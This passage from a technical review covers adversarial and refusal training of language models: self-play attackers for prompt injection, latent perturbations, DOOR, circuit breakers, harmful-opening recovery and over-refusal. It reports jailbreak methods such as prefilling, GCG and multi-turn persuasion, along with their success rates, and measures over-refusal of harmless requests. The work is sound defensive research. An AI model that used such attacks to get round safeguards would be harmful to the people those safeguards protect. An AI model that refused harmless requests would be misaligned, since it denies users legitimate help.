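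Contractors with the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. An ordinary test on about 100,000 randomly drawn snippets could not detect this improvement. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 snippets that described injuries.

Robustness partly carried over to other attacks. The tool-assisted attack took longer against each successive classifier, even before the training data contained any tool-assisted examples. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different strategies, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Although the time needed to find a failure doubled, a determined attacker could still find one in less than an hour.

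### Models that search for failures

OpenAI has since trained a model to do the contractors' job. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions the user never gave. In self-play training, the attacking model earns a reward for each valid attack that works, and the defending models earn rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their task. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model.

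Self-play also counters saturation in reinforcement learning, because an attacker that learns alongside the defender will keep finding attacks that sometimes succeed. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders trained against a learning attacker were more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could try out and refine its attacks first. But a learning attacker that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while a varied group of defenders led it to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

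OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks from GPT-Red and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests, although noisy labels and ambiguous cases lowered some of the scores. It also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition. Those people could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against new human attackers.

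In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, applied a similar loop to refusals. In each round, three automated attack methods search for harmful responses from the current model. An AI agent then tries different ways of training the model on the successful attacks. The best resulting model replaces the current one only if it is safer and keeps nearly all of the original model's ability to follow instructions and willingness to answer harmless requests.

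The table gives ASRs for two attacks that were not used in training, and the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered. One attack interferes with the model's reasoning about safety, and the other, X-Teaming, adapts over several turns of conversation.

| Model | Reasoning attack: before, after | X-Teaming: before, after | Harmless requests answered: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
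| Qwen3.6-27B | 72%, 4% | 80.5%, 17.0% | 96.0%, 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 98%, 18% | 100%, 27.7% | 96.0%, 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100%, 0% | 98.7%, 37.7% | 96.4%, 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 82%, 6% | 64.8%, 43.4% | 88.4%, 85.6% |

The model also became more robust to attacks that the loop had not mined. The average attack success rate for X-Teaming fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Among four leading commercial and open models, the lowest rate was 56.7%, for GPT-5.6-Luna. If that version of GPT-5.6 had the training against prompt injection, the protection did not extend to persuasion over several turns.

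The recipes changed the attacks, the training method and the mix of other data together, so it is unclear which change made the loop work. Adversarial training by itself gave uneven results. MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI on X-Teaming for the Qwen model but left DeepSeek's rate at 97.5%. Side effects also varied, with Ministral losing 5 points on a test of graduate-level science questions while the other three models held steady or improved. For every model, the loop ended after one to three accepted rounds, when no further update passed the checks, although X-Teaming still often succeeded.

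### Failures created inside the model

Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations while the model reads an ordinary harmful request, rather than searching for adversarial text. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical version. It uses sixteen gradient steps to find a change of limited size, applied at four places in the network, that makes a harmful answer more likely and a safe one less likely. Training then teaches the model to give the safe answer despite the change.

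Perturbing a model's activations during training turns an easy example back into a hard one without changing the request, the refusal or the loss function. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that small changes to activations can defeat the safety training of well-aligned models, and that training on such changes in the most fragile layers improved resistance on held-out cases of the same kind.

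Whether this protects against real text depends on the attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier methods keep producing the same failure, plain compliance, while real attacks produce many kinds. Their method looks for 512 changes at once, each of which shifts the model's later activations strongly and in the same way across many requests, but in a different direction from the others. Neither their method nor the earlier ones used the test attacks in training. The table gives the average harmfulness of responses to two of these attacks, from 0 to 100, with the range for four earlier methods.

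| Model | Translated requests: untrained, earlier methods, new method | Requests disguised as code: untrained, earlier methods, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8, 5.6–6.4, 3.7 | 23.3, 18.9–20.2, 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0, 4.1–4.6, 3.5 | 22.3, 18.7–19.2, 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5, 9.9–11.3, 6.2 | 25.9, 21.4–22.8, 8.9 |

The earlier methods carried over well to translated requests and hardly at all to code. The more varied changes helped with both.

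An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B comes close to separating hardness from variety. All versions trained on the same refusals with the same cross-entropy loss. The version trained without activation changes reached the lowest training loss, and did so fastest, but was more vulnerable than the others. This fits the saturation hypothesis, since the model soon stopped learning from ordinary refusals. A single activation change aimed at one harmful answer helped, but much less than the full set, although it was also designed to make every example hard. The 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as all 512. Large gradient weights were therefore not enough, and the additional robustness came from covering more kinds of failure.

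Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* by training on generated requests. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write requests to fit a given harmful answer. For each harmful behavior, they kept the 16 requests that worked best against the original model and trained on them while perturbing how the model represents the words. The table gives ASRs for Llama-3-8B and its XSTest helpfulness score.

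| Training | Optimized text | Random alterations | Requests from the diffusion model | Any of five attacks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Perturbations only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Perturbations and optimized text | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion requests only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
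| Diffusion requests and perturbations | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Models trained with methods that stopped nearly all the familiar attacks still failed on 77% to 94% of the harmful behaviors when the diffusion model wrote the requests. The much better result in the last row mostly reflects robustness to a kind of input that the researchers had mined, because the same generator wrote the requests for both training and testing. Robustness to the diffusion requests can also carry over poorly to other attacks. The model in the fifth row resisted most of those requests but still failed 88% of the time against random alterations. All the methods also made the model less helpful on XSTest.

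When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 diffusion requests per behavior that had worked best against the original model, it resisted 78% of attacks. Training on the 16 that had worked worst gave 39% at the same level of helpfulness, and training on a single effective request per behavior gave 46%. Real failures therefore helped far more than the same number of requests that the model already handled. But the perturbations should have made both sets hard, so gradient weight probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The least effective requests may also have been garbled or off the subject, since the quality of the generated text varied.

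Hu and colleagues also removed the loss thresholds from an earlier version of the perturbation method and found that robustness improved. If those thresholds stopped training once the loss was low enough, this is a small piece of direct evidence that stopping too early leaves a model less robust. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 samples and can badly damage a model's usefulness, although Chen and colleagues used about 3,000 prompts and kept general test scores within a few points of the originals.

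### When hard examples make training worse

Hard-example mining relies on the label being right when the model disagrees with it. Suppose that 1% of the refusal data wrongly shows compliance and that the model refuses 99% of the time. In a pool of 10,000 examples, the 100 mislabeled ones each have a loss of 4.6. A request that the model wrongly complies with 90% of the time has a loss of only 2.3, so a batch of the 64 hardest examples would contain only mislabeled ones.

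DPO has the same problem without any mining. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out that DPO's strongest updates fall on pairs that the model ranks worse than its reference copy does, and mislabeled pairs tend to be among them. A small share of wrong pairs can then cancel the updates from all the correct ones, as in the earlier example of contradictory labels. They used disagreement among several models to weaken the updates on doubtful pairs, which improved on plain DPO. They tested this only on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

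Correctly labeled pairs can also be too hard. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked preference pairs by their DPO loss under models trained on the half of the data that didn't include them. Different models learned the pairs in a similar order. Leaving out the hardest 40% or 50% improved the results for four models on two datasets, and the resulting method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 points over DPO. The best share of the data to keep grew from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a small model's capacity.

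To check whether the hard pairs were simply mislabeled, they swapped the labels of the hardest 40%. This did not help, which rules out most of those labels being wrong. As many as half could still have been wrong, because swapping also spoils the correct labels, and the two effects would then have canceled out.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the margin between an AI judge's ratings of two responses, rather than by how strongly the trained model preferred one. Pairs with a small margin counted as hard. They divided UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences, into easy, middle and hard parts, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The easy pairs gave the best win rates and the hard pairs the worst. Pang and colleagues suggest that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly alike.

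They then kept the hard pairs but changed the loss. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easy pairs, then uses SFT to imitate the preferred response in each of the 7,387 hard pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% with DPO to 14.4% with MixDPO. In an ablation with the same first stage, the SFT step did better on this measure than either discarding the hard pairs or continuing with DPO, so examples that are harmful under one loss can still be useful under another.

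The benefit was fragile, however. Moving about half the data to SFT reduced the corrected win rate to 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO 20.4%. These tests also seem to weaken the case for simply removing hard pairs. Gao and colleagues' filter had a slightly lower corrected win rate than plain DPO for Llama-3-8B, and a far lower one for the instruction-tuned version, at 3.3% against 19.5%.

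### Unusual requests with clear labels

The evidence against training on hard pairs, such as FocalPO's gains, comes mostly from general chat data. It may not apply to safety, where hard examples are often unusual but clearly labeled. Hu and colleagues note that a model may refuse a complicated optimized attack but comply when someone translates the request into another language or puts it in the past tense. Neither change makes the request less harmful, so the right response is just as clear.

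Such a request can be easy by one measure of difficulty and hard by the other. Refusing a dangerous request is much safer than fulfilling it, so a competent judge would rate the two responses far apart, and the pair would count as easy by Pang and colleagues' measure even if the model always complied. By Gao and colleagues' measure, it could be among the hardest pairs, because models trained on the rest of the data would have seen little like it. A filter based on that measure could then remove the examples needed to train a rare behavior.

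The adversarial training trials support this reply, at least early in the loop. For ReSI, training on the mined failures produced large gains on attacks outside the training data, which should not have happened if those failures had been mostly errors. Attacks built from a known harmful request also keep that request's label. Some GPT-Red tasks are even easier to label, because a program can check whether the model revealed a secret number.

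The labels probably get worse as the loop continues, because more of the remaining failures are ambiguous. Suppose a search finds ten clear failures for every ambiguous one. If training then removes 99% of the clear failures and none of the ambiguous ones, the next search finds ten ambiguous cases for every clear one. Redwood's contractors did drift toward borderline examples, especially against the more robust classifiers. The worst failure in a sample of ten from the original classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample only implied that a character's father had died.

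Ziegler and colleagues treated training examples that a contractor marked "unsure" as injuries. When they tested the final classifiers, two other people checked each new attack and a third settled disagreements. Erring toward caution did little harm in their task, because the system could reject about a quarter of harmless sentences and generate others. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would not be very useful. ReSI therefore adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks whenever an update makes the model refuse too much. After these additions, the model also can't tell from the form of an attack alone that a request is harmful.

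## Trials of training objectives built for robust refusal

Some researchers have designed new training objectives for refusal instead of adjusting the weights or examples in an existing one. Most of these objectives change both the loss and the training data, so the most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change only one.

### DOOR and W-DOOR

Zhao and colleagues designed Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) to fix what they see as DPO's main fault, that it stops raising a refusal's score once that score has gained a little more than the harmful response's. DOOR gives each response its own term in the loss:

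−ln P(refusal | request, harmful opening) − (2/β)·ln σ(−βd).

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a refusal that follows the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The second is an unlearning loss that makes the whole harmful response less likely. In this second term, d is the change in that response's log-probability since training began, and β is a constant set to 0.5. A further cross-entropy term on ordinary instructions, with 80% of the total weight, protects the model's general abilities.

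W-DOOR, a variant, also weights each token of the refusal. The weight is the ratio of the token's probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 5, a token that DPO made 1,000 times as likely gets a weight of 4.0, and a token that DPO made half as likely gets 0.87. The weights are meant to emphasize words such as "cannot" that turn a response from compliance to refusal.

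### Where DOOR stops pushing

Zhao and colleagues state that DOOR's effective learning rate for the refusal's logit "is always 1", but this is true of one term in the gradient, not the total. Their derivation also contains a softmax term that lowers every response's logit in proportion to that response's probability. When the refusal is nearly certain, this term acts almost entirely on the refusal's logit and cancels most of the increase from the first term.

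To see the total, suppose the model chooses between whole responses, each with its own logit, and the refusal has probability p. Without a harmful opening, the push on the refusal's logit is

(1 − p) + 2σ(βd)·p.

The first part comes from the refusal term and the second from unlearning, which shifts the harmful response's lost probability to the other responses. The push is exactly 1 at the start, when d is 0, and falls to about 0.02 once the refusal has reached 99% probability and the harmful response has become e^10 times less likely.

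DOOR therefore moves the stopping point instead of removing it. DPO's gradient depends on how far the model has moved from its reference copy, so it can almost vanish while a harmful answer is still 22,000 times as likely as the refusal, as in the earlier example. DOOR's refusal term depends on the refusal's absolute probability, so its gradient would still be at nearly full strength in that case.

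Plain SFT has the same advantage, since DOOR's refusal term is also cross-entropy. The relevant comparison for saturation is therefore DPO against SFT, while comparing SFT with DOOR tests the value of unlearning.

W-DOOR's token weights do not prevent fading either, because they multiply a gradient that still goes to zero. But the W-DOOR loss, as written, also applies the unlearning term to each harmful token separately. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of each of 100 harmful tokens by 0.2. The log-probability of the whole response has then fallen by 20, and DOOR's unlearning weight has dropped from 1 to about 0.0001, while W-DOOR's unlearning weight for each token is still 0.95. This could explain why W-DOOR was better at unlearning the later parts of harmful responses, though Zhao and colleagues attribute that improvement to the token weights on the refusal.

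### How much of the gain came from the loss

Zhao and colleagues trained the aligned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. They then tested the models against prefilling attacks with 3 to 25 harmful tokens, multi-turn conversations that gradually lead to a harmful request, and GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that search for text to add to a request. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Representation Rerouting is a method that changes the model's internal activations.

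| Training | Prefilling | Conversations | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.7% | 52.1% | 30.7% | 19.8% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8% | 21.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement against prefilling came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples with harmful openings, without a new loss. SFT cut the success rate by 47.6 points, and W-DOOR cut it by 51.3. DOOR improved on SFT by 1.6 points, or about three of the 180 test requests. However, W-DOOR halved the failures that remained after SFT.

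An ablation kept each loss but removed the harmful openings from the training data. Every method became much less robust to prefilling, which also suggests that the data matters for robustness. DPO gained less from the openings than the SFT-based methods did, so the loss seems to affect how much a model learns from the new examples.

The gap between DPO (21.0%) and SFT (7.1%) is the best evidence here that an earlier stopping point does harm. But Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether this DPO run used harmful openings. If it did not, the difference in training data could explain much of the gap. DPO and SFT were also almost equal against GCG and AutoDAN, which try to change how the model begins its response. That is where a larger refusal margin should help most. DOOR did better than SFT against both attacks, probably because of its unlearning term.

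Most of the robustness appeared in the first of the ten passes. A later stopping point should matter most late in training, after DPO's gradient has shrunk, so the early gains fit better with models quickly learning to handle a context they had rarely seen. But with β at 0.5, DPO reaches a margin of 5 once the refusal has become e^10 times as likely relative to the harmful response. Its gradient might shrink within the first pass, so the timing doesn't rule out saturation. DPO was still changing the model in later passes, since it continued to damage general ability more than the SFT-based methods did.

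None of these objectives helped Llama much in conversations. The model trained with W-DOOR failed in 42 of the 94 conversations, compared with 49 for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. W-DOOR helped Gemma more, reducing its failure rate from 55.4% to 34.7%. The training data had no conversations of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the weak results.

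### When DPO makes the refusal less likely

DPO has a second fault that is easy to mistake for saturation. Its loss rewards a larger gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and this gap can grow while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

The cause is partly how a model represents similar responses. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its internal state and that token's output vector. Suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (3, 1), (3, 2) and (−3, −2). Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the internal state along the difference between their vectors, (0, −1). Each unit of movement changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +2, respectively. The loss falls because the logit for "No" rises relative to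 the logit for "Never", but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

Real models behaved in much the same way. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B with DPO on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

Similarly, training two aligned models to refuse harmful requests with direct preference optimization (DPO) made them refuse less often. The researchers had each model write two responses to harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set with 45 categories of request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates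 on new requests fell by similar amounts.

Saturation would leave the refusal's probability too low, but it would not push that probability below its starting value, as displacement does. A loss that pushed for longer in the same direction could make displacement worse. Displacement also occurred with IPO, which pulls the margin toward a fixed target, so the shape of DPO's tail does not cause it.

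Selecting which training pairs to use worked better than changing the loss. The researchers scored each pair by how similar the model's internal states were on its two responses, and kept the least similar 5%. DPO on those pairs no longer reduced refusals. Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than selecting pairs did. *More is Less* found that the responses in a pair can be too easy to tell apart, and these results show that they can also be too similar, even when the model wrote both.

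Displacement probably explains part of DOOR's advantage over DPO. Zhao and colleagues found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. If DPO's training signal had only faded, that probability would not have fallen. DOOR's refusal term raises the probability directly, which corrects both the fading signal and displacement, so the comparison with DPO cannot show how much of the advantage comes from correcting each.

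### Training the model to recover

The harmful openings in DOOR follow a method that Qi and colleagues tested with ordinary cross-entropy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it to repeat its original responses to ordinary instructions.

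| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The new examples imitate prefilling, but training on them also made the model more resistant to the other attacks. Attack success fell most with varied sampling settings on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

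This experiment alone cannot show how much of the benefit came from the openings and how much from more refusal training. In the comparison described earlier, Lyu and colleagues tested extra refusal training on its own and found that further training on ordinary refusals left the model vulnerable to prefilling.

Lyu and colleagues treat recovery as adversarial training. Their method compares 32 candidate positions in a refusal, inserts harmful text at the most damaging one, where the recovery margin is smallest, and trains the model to refuse again. This keeps the loss large even if most positions have become easy to recover from.

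On 200 harmful requests from another test set, the method cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 34.5% to 2.5% for GCG, and from 7.5% to 1.0% for an attack in which another model rewrites the request. These tests compared the method only with the original model, so they don't show whether the search improves on training with simple harmful openings. Tests on Gemma-2-9B made that comparison, with mixed results. With 100 harmful tokens inside a refusal, the method lowered ASR to 6.6%, compared with 24.8% for training on simple openings. With 100 harmful tokens at the start, the method did worse, at 29.2% compared with 22.6%.

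### A penalty that does not fade with success

Bach and colleagues tried to complete safety training with a penalty on tokens that the base model favors more than the aligned model does. At each position in a harmful answer, the method penalizes the squared logits of the 100 tokens with the largest difference. The penalty depends on the size of those logits, not on whether the model refuses, so it does not fade as refusal becomes reliable.

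The same loss trains the model to imitate a teacher on school mathematics problems. The teacher's logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. If safety training had raised a logit margin from −5 to 5, the teacher's margin would be 7. The loss stops changing the model once it matches the teacher, much as the squared loss in IPO stops once the model reaches its target.

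| Model | Prefilling ASR before | Prefilling ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method helped every model, though Qwen2.5 still failed on nearly half the requests. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

Bach and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' harmful-openings method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two methods performed almost equally well, with prefilling ASRs of 0.5% and 0.8%, GCG ASRs of 0.4% and 1.6%, and the same rate of harmful responses after later fine-tuning on harmless data. With the right examples, a loss that fades thus did about as well as a penalty that doesn't. However, the scores are so close to zero that a real difference might not have shown up, and there was no such comparison on the harder models.

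### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the model's internal activations instead of its choice of words. Representation Rerouting, the main version, comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). It runs the trained model and a frozen copy of the original on the same harmful text and compares their activations. If θ is the angle between the two sets of activations, the loss is

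max(0, cos θ).

A second term keeps activations on harmless text, and on refusals, close to the original.

The rerouting loss goes flat at 90 degrees, where the cosine reaches zero. Before that point, its slope with respect to the angle has magnitude sin θ, so the gradient is weak at first, when the activations nearly coincide, and strongest just before it stops. The gradient of cross-entropy instead fades gradually. The rerouting gradient also weakens if the activations grow longer, because a longer vector needs a larger change to turn by the same angle, and the researchers observed that the activations often grew dramatically.

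In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Representation Rerouting had the lowest ASR in conversations and against both automated attacks, so a loss can stop completely and still produce a robust model. Its training data gave it an advantage against the automated attacks, because its harmful examples resembled HarmBench, the source of the requests for those attacks. That would not explain its success in conversations, which used SORRY-Bench requests. The prefilling attacks also used SORRY-Bench, but Representation Rerouting was weaker against them than even DPO, so differences in coverage alone do not explain the pattern.

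In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate by directly changing the numerical representations of the input tokens. An attacker who can only type text cannot do this, and Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to realistic attacks. But it does show that the original tests overestimated robustness to this kind of attack. Removing the refusal term increased robustness but damaged the model's general abilities.

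### Separate losses for reasoning and answer

A model that reasons before it answers may reason safely and then give a harmful answer, or do the reverse. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found that such mismatches made up about 15% of the failures in a model they had trained on written safety reasoning. Their method, AW-DPO, applies the DPO loss separately to the reasoning and to the answer. A judge model scores both for harmfulness, and the method gives more weight to the part whose score differs more between the preferred and rejected responses.

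AW-DPO splits the loss between the reasoning and the answer, which can keep an easy part of a response from saturating the loss before the model learns the rest. Suppose the margin is 6 on the reasoning but −1 on the answer, meaning the model still favors the wrong answer. Plain DPO adds the margins to get 5, so its gradient weight is only 0.0067. With equal weights on the two parts, AW-DPO gives the answer a gradient weight of 0.37, about 55 times as large.

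The table gives ASRs averaged over plain requests and 20 kinds of attack.

| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with reasoning | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.99% | 7.57% | 9.11% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.29% | 7.60% | 1.04% | 0.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.22% | 5.42% | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.23% | 6.57% | 3.78% | 0.91% |

AW-DPO had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) in every model, but its advantage over DPO was small in the two newer Llama models. For Llama-3.2-3B, halving AW-DPO's learning rate raised the ASR from 0.58% to 1.85%, a bigger change than the difference between AW-DPO and DPO.

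In Llama-2 and Mistral, most of AW-DPO's advantage over DPO came from translated requests. AW-DPO cut the ASR on these from 26.4% to 4.1% in Llama-2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% in Mistral. On plain requests, Llama-2 did slightly worse with AW-DPO than with DPO. These results would be expected if plain DPO neglected unusual requests, but the baseline's earlier training may also matter. Hu and colleagues list their DPO baseline as following safety SFT and don't mention reasoning. If that run started from the model trained without reasoning, its weakness in other languages may come from the SFT stage. Adding reasoning to the SFT data had already cut Llama-2's ASR on translated requests from 50.3% to 7.8%, with the same cross-entropy objective.

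### A loss that stops early on purpose

Early saturation can protect a refusal during later fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues designed a loss for companies that let customers fine-tune an aligned model. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient on each token by

2σ(−βₜu),

where u is how far the token's log-probability has risen above its value in the aligned model. The constant βₜ depends on the position t. It is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

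The weight starts at 1 at every position, but as a token becomes more likely, it falls much faster near the beginning of the response. When u is 2, meaning the token has become about seven times as likely, the weight is 0.04 at the second token and 0.90 at the tenth. Fine-tuning can then change the content of later text but can do little to replace "I cannot" with an agreeable opening.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 4.6% with this loss and 88.9% with ordinary cross-entropy. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 3.2% and 23.4%, and summary quality was only slightly lower with this loss (50.1, compared with 51.7). The drop was larger for school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with this loss and 41.7% with cross-entropy. The protection depends on who runs the training, because an attacker who has the model's weights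 can use cross-entropy instead.

### Over-refusal as the cost

Stronger refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* traces part of this problem to gradients. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, gradients from different harmful requests were similar and concentrated in a few directions, perhaps because refusals are repetitive. Gradients from harmless requests were more scattered.

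The researchers then took harmless requests that sound dangerous and computed two gradients for each, one for teaching the model to refuse and one for teaching it to help. The gradients from harmful requests were more like the refusal gradients. A training step on harmful requests can therefore also raise the refusal margin on harmless requests that sound similar, even when every label is correct.

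Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests and removes those directions from the updates on harmless requests that resemble them. It leaves the updates from harmful requests unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request.

The table compares the original models with models trained on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless look-alikes. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones come from OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult test of over-refusal.

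| Model | Harmless requests answered: original, SFT, GOAL | Harmful requests handled safely: original, SFT, GOAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5%, 66.0%, 77.0% | 96%, 96%, 96% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0%, 59.0%, 73.0% | 96%, 97%, 97% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3%, 58.1%, 70.1% | 90%, 96%, 97% |

In both Llama models, ordinary SFT on this data produced most of the improvement, and GOAL added 11 to 14 points. In Gemma, SFT slightly increased over-refusal on this test, and GOAL reversed the increase.

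The harmful openings may cause over-refusal in a different way. Zhao and colleagues cut harmful answers at random points, so some openings are too short to contain anything harmful. A model trained on them may learn to refuse after a harmless phrase such as "Step 1". On XSTest, they report that the original Llama-3-8B refused 40.9% of prompts, compared with 39.6% after SFT, 40.7% after DOOR, 44.0% after W-DOOR and 45.6% after DPO. They describe the test as 350 safe prompts, but XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so these rates may include some correct refusals. The DOOR and W-DOOR rates reported for Llama are also identical to those reported for Gemma, which suggests a copying error.

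In measurements taken during training, over-refusal did not rise after the first of ten passes. It often fell while robustness to prefilling improved slightly, so the best balance between the two usually came at the end of the tenth pass.

Saturation offers a possible explanation. As the model's refusal rate on a harmful request rises from 60% to 99%, the request's gradient weight falls from 0.4 to 0.01, so training on it also does less to make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble it. A harmless request that the model still refuses 60% of the time has a weight of 0.6, so training on such requests can then reverse the earlier over-refusal. A loss that kept a large weight on harmful requests would build larger refusal margins, but it would also keep pushing the model to refuse harmless look-alikes. To keep the model useful, it would need more of those look-alikes in the training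 data or a correction like GOAL's.
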